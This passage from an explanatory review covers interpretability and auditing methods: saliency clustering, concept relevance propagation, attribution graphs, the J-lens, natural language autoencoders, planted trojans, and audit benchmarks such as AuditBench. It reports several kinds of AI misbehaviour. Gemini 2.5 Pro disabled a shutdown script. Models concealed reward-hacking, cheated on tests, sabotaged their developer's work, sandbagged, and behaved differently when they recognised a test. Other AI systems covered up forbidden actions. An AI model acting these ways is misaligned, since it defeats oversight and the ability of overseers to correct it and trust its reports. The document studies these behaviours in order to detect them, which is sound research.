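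The researchers applied this to two classifiers of everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a tag in one corner naming their source. One classifier, an older design that was not a deep network, had four groups of maps for horses. One group highlighted horses and riders, another hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and the remaining two highlighted the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

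Clustering contributed more with the second classifier, a deep network, because the researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps. This network accepted only square images, and the padding added at the edges of aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the padding, a pattern the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used it.

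Clustering can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, but it compares where the maps are bright, not what the pictures show there. This is probably why a single tag produced two groups, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures, since shrinking the maps to the same shape would leave the tag in different places. A shortcut that overlaps the object might also not form its own group. If a network recognised some lifeboats by the hull's colour and others by its shape, both kinds of map would highlight the hull. A shortcut that appears in every picture of a class would not form a separate group either, although a person might recognise it in any of the maps.

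Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged maps to follow a network as it learned the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For each object in the game, they divided the average LRP score of its pixels by the average for the whole screen. Over six training runs, the paddle gained importance as the network learned to aim the ball. The corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall, gained importance later.

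These accounts are general but contain no hidden units, so they belong with class prototypes and extracted rules.

### Explaining one picture with known units

In 2018, Chris Olah and colleagues combined feature visualisation with saliency in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For a single photograph, their interface showed synthesised pictures of what the network detected at each position and estimated how much each channel contributed to a class. A user could see that floppy ears counted towards "Labrador retriever", whereas a saliency map alone would only have highlighted part of the dog.

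*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar method based on LRP, called concept relevance propagation (CRP). At a chosen layer, CRP keeps only one channel's share of the score, sets the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels as in LRP. This gives a saliency map for that channel. The maps for all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map, because LRP passes each channel's share down independently.

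Separating the channels can change which part of a picture seems most important. Suppose an ordinary map gives a bird's head 6 points and its body 5. If the head's points are split equally between a channel for red spots and one for black eyes, while all the body's points come from a channel for dots, then the dots are the most important single feature. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, Achtibat and colleagues found that the ordinary map highlighted the head, but the dotted texture contributed more to the prediction than any other feature.

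Researchers can find out what a channel means by collecting the images in which it contributed most to an output, rather than those that activate it most. In one image classifier, the images that most strongly activated a group of channels suggested that the channels responded to white strokes. The images in which the channels contributed most showed that the network used them mainly for written characters. Researchers can also collect a separate set of images for each class, which should help with channels that have several uses. People still have to name what they see, so the names can be wrong in the same ways as other unit descriptions.

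The researchers found the group of channels by studying one photograph of a safe. Its saliency map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another. The network became less confident but could still recognise the safe, so it was not relying on the watermark alone. They then searched the dataset for other images in which one of these channels, number 361, contributed strongly. They found that pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers also had watermarks that helped the network classify them.

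In this example, explaining one prediction identified a channel in a hidden layer, and examining that channel revealed a fault that affected many classes. The search also showed that deleting the channel would be a poor remedy, because the network used it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

CRP can also distinguish units that respond to nearly the same things. Four channels in a later layer of the same classifier all activated on buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the two that responded to round buttons counted in favour of the correct class, while one that responded to keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, these roles were almost reversed. A description of what activates these channels would therefore leave out how the network uses them.

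Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps non-experts. They trained one classifier to use a thick black border around images and another to ignore it. Participants then judged from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Their balanced accuracy was about 81% with CRP, 64% with Grad-CAM (which produces coarse saliency maps) and 52% with integrated gradients. Participants rated the CRP explanations as the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. The improvement is large, but the participants knew which fault to look for, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

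### Attribution graphs

A CRP map shows how much a channel contributed to a prediction. For language models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went further in *Circuit Tracing* by tracing how learned features affect one another on the way to an output. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for one prompt and one next token. They build it as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on a large body of text. This is a transcoder in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones.
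2. Run the model on the prompt. Replace each MLP's output with the contributions of the active features, plus an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token's stream takes from the others, at their values for this prompt. Do the same for the rescaling of the stream.
4. Calculate the effect of each feature on later ones. After the previous step, the input to a feature is a plain sum, and an earlier feature's contribution to it is

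   edge = earlier feature's activation × weight between the two features.

5. Remove the features with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.
6. Name the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

One of the clearest graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the sum, and others determine that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they did the same for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments support the two separate paths but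 not every detail of how they work.

The features come from training on many texts, but the graph describes only one prompt. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a direct weight of 1.5 to another, so the edge between them is 3. On a prompt where the first feature is inactive, the edge disappears even though the weight is the same. The attention patterns are also specific to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can be accurate there and wrong further away.

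Reading the weights between features directly, without reference to a prompt, is misleading because some are interference weights, which connect features that are never active together. The researchers reduced this problem by giving more importance to connections between features that are often active together. Because this correction relies heavily on how often features coincide, it can miss cases in which one feature prevents another from activating. They had more success when they limited the analysis to features active on 10,000 addition problems. Most of the connections among these features made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for the single problem 36 + 59.

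Fixing the attention patterns can leave out the most interesting step. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. The error terms can also hide a great deal. In a request for harmful software, error terms made up almost the whole graph for the part with scrambled letters and capitals.

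Ameisen and colleagues also compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graphs with what happens when the first feature is ablated in the real model. The correlation was 0.72, which makes a graph a good source of hypotheses. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, accordingly described them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

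### Reading a layer as a list of words

Other methods translate a language model's activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at an earlier layer of a transformer, skips the remaining layers, applies the model's final conversion into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works reasonably well near the end of the model, but in earlier layers the results are often meaningless because the model encodes information differently there.

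Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic corrected for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the stream at one token would change the final stream at that token and later ones. They averaged these gradients over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. For an activation h, the lens gives

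scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the set of weights that turns the final stream into token scores. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

The J-lens is a general tool made from single-case explanations. A gradient from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept and how it is using that concept in that prompt. Averaging these gradients over many prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency. This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the layer, and activating that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point.

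Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be written as a sum of so few directions, with no negative weights. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account from July, gives an example. Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the layers, the J-lens listed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. As *J-Space* (2026) points out, Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new claim is that such steps share a set of directions.

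The best evidence for a link between general and single-case explanation comes from making one change inside a model and asking it several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But some abilities don't depend on the J-space. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

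The J-space is another example of a small but important part of a representation. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues split concept directions into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then used each part to try to change which item Claude said it was thinking of. Changes along the inside part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for equally strong changes along the outside part.

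A J-lens reading describes one layer at one token of one prompt, in a vocabulary learned from many prompts. The word "spider" in a reading means that the current activation shares something with activations that generally make the model more likely to write "spider". The reading does not show which words in the prompt led to the concept, as a saliency map might, or whether the answer depends on the concept. Establishing that dependence in the legs example required replacing "spider" with "ant".

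The lens also has a limited vocabulary, because each direction corresponds to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on an open model. The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, found several close similarities in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic states that its experiments do not show that Claude has experiences.

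### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two more language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. Record the residual stream at one token and one layer.
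2. Insert this activation into a prompt for the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of a token. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original activation from it.
4. Measure the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller difference.

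If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. But this objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Some early training runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each token, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. After this step the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and after the full training 60–80%. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries in response to a request to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about", which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

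They checked whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

Invented detail was a bigger problem. The researchers ran the verbaliser on known texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each claim the descriptions made about the texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Statements about the general subject were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed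 the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the text. When a description is of the model planning a rhyme or suspecting a test, there is no passage to compare it with, and the verbaliser might have inferred something the activation does not encode. Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. In a couplet where the model was going to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

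### Auditing with descriptions

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

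In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had not planned to deceive.

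They also looked for signs that the model recognised a safety or ability test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they read descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% for 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But the measure can miss many cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it was being tested. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one.

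In a more controlled trial, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known fault. Its training first taught it about biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, but features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

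The autoencoder helped only under some conditions. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, without the rest of its later training data, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. It mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to their cause, and did little to increase the number of habits they found. The results also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. One trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but none that mentioned reward models. In an audit of an unfamiliar model, nobody would know in advance which layer to use.

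## Which kind of explanation helps people find faults?

Usually nobody knows what faults a network has, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has helped people find them. Researchers have therefore planted faults, given people or AI agents different kinds of explanation, and counted how often they found the faults.

### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet with a few altered examples. Four were triggered by a small picture. When a smiley emoji was pasted into a photograph, for example, the network labelled the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four were triggered by a style, such as the texture of elephant skin across the whole image. The last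 four were triggered by ordinary objects that happened to be in the photograph. The network labelled photographs containing a fork "cicada" 31% of the time. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

A saliency map cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the image, just as saliency methods gave water a score of zero for the lifeboat in the museum. The user would first need a picture with the trigger, and such pictures are rare. Casper and colleagues pasted a patch into one in 3,000 training images. At that rate, a random sample of 100 training images has about a 3% chance of including a patched image, and a clean test set contains none.

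The researchers gave 16 saliency methods this advantage anyway by running them on images that contained a patch. They then measured how closely each map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all.

They then tested nine methods that synthesise a trigger without any examples of it. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures it produced and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked reliably for styles. People did best when they saw pictures from all nine methods, though not by a statistically significant margin.

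Some of the best methods came from research on attacking networks. One adjusts the latent code of an image generator until pasting the generated picture into other photographs makes the network give the target answer. Another, SNAFUE, starts from such pictures and searches for real ones that produce similar activations, because people find real objects easier to describe. Feature visualisation in Fourier space, the 2017 technique, was among the least successful. Visualising the hidden units that contributed most to the target class helped less than visualising the class's own output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across several units, each of which also responds to irrelevant things.

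General explanations therefore did better than saliency maps, but the useful ones resembled class prototypes more than explanations of hidden units. The comparison is loose, since the researchers scored the maps by how closely they matched the patch, but scored the synthesised pictures by people's answers. The researchers also gave the synthesis methods the trojan's target class. An auditor without that information would have to search all 1,000 classes, and would have no list of eight possible triggers.

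### Cues that users did not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that the user has no reason to suspect. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to assess arthritis in knees and to recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

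They tested saliency maps, TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. When the user knew what to look for, all three could help confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes. Saliency maps and TCAV worked poorly for the blur, even when the user knew about it.

The saliency maps also raised false alarms, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network uses it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. On hand X-rays, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for a sound network that ignored the tag. On pictures of dogs, the sound network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty network's.

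TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it tests only the concepts a user supplies. When the researchers did not include the planted cue among those concepts, the scores for the others did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound networks.

In a separate study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

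| Explanation | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation made people more doubtful about the faulty network, but none led them to reject it. The training images made them equally doubtful about the sound network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. This is a limited advantage for concept vectors, because these people already knew from the warning what kind of fault to expect.

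*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. Researchers had also found unsuspected shortcuts by clustering saliency maps, such as the padding around pictures of aeroplanes, but in that case the cue was present in the images they examined.

### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a language model and other people try to discover it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Four teams examined a model that secretly exploited biases in reward models, and three teams found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so that others could test their tools on it.

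The game showed that an audit can uncover an objective the model conceals. It provides much weaker evidence about which tools to use. With four teams and one model, skill or luck could explain why one team did better than another, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described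 the behaviour.

The agent could always chat with the model. The best additions to ordinary chat did not look inside the model at all:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| the agent compares normal answers with answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

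In the three successful cases, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

The other internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on both types of model.

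Autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when autoencoder features about AI governance guided its questions. Supplying the first words of the model's answers worked better still, in 15 of 16 runs. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool for examining the models' internals exposed this, but having the models write the user's next message did, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

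The autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles all used activations from 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only with certain users might leave little trace in those activations, much as a saliency map cannot highlight a trigger that is missing from the input. Even good evidence did not always help. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

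These results depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same features. The success of raw text depends partly on how the models learned. Raw text exposed over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, probably because a model trained on such documents tends to write more of them. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so faults that arise in ordinary training could be harder to find.

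Reading a model's outputs can be enough to find a fault when the model does not hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a blind test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts that an automated agent had collected. The agent's summaries and average scores flagged only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single transcripts got lost among the rest. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors who saw only a model's outputs could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

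### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Results like these have changed what two leading laboratories work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives three main reasons. Models had become capable enough for researchers to study important safety problems directly. Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, in the team and elsewhere. And most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments.

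Nanda and colleagues now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal, such as finding a planted objective. They believe such tasks would have saved them time on sparse autoencoders, because they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. They learned far more from practical tests, such as those with classifiers, which gave disappointing results. The team still recommends autoencoders for exploration, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the method's successes. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks a suitable dataset is more useful.

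They also advise trying the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

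Their main example of a useful internal method comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This figure is only a rough guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, since steering can have side effects, but the original outputs alone would have given false reassurance. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple steering direction.

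### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more emphasis on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that outputs may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did, and the model's own account may leave that out.

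The team has also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but easier to translate activations into text. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models now rely on tools of this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. That caution fits the fact that natural language autoencoders produce invented details.

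Google DeepMind's team will use any method that works, including those that never look inside a model. Anthropic argues for looking inside largely because it expects reading outputs to work less well in future. The AuditBench results do not contradict that expectation, because it was still fairly easy to prompt the tested models into showing their hidden behaviour.

### The case for seeking a full account

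In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues that it is too early to give up. Gao points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to what the network does, and says that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The revived case for readable neurons, if it holds up, would strengthen this argument.

A correct account of the whole mechanism could also help people find faults that nobody has thought to plant. Every benchmark described here starts with a fault its designers chose, so a method can do well by being good at finding that sort of fault. A full account would not depend on that choice. But nobody has produced one for a large model, so no test has yet compared it with methods that take less work.

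*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging internal methods and prompting by the same task results, even though internal methods take more work. It argues that researchers keep methods that score well, even if those methods add little understanding. The warning about what task scores leave out is reasonable, but without some external test it is hard to know whether a satisfying explanation is true.

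A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected more broadly that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries around their eventual uses. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and want some researchers to continue with it. But they think its appeal already draws too many, and suggest that researchers spend at most a few weeks on an idea before checking whether it helps with a real task. Anthropic's team also still does some basic research, including work on how models generalise from their training.
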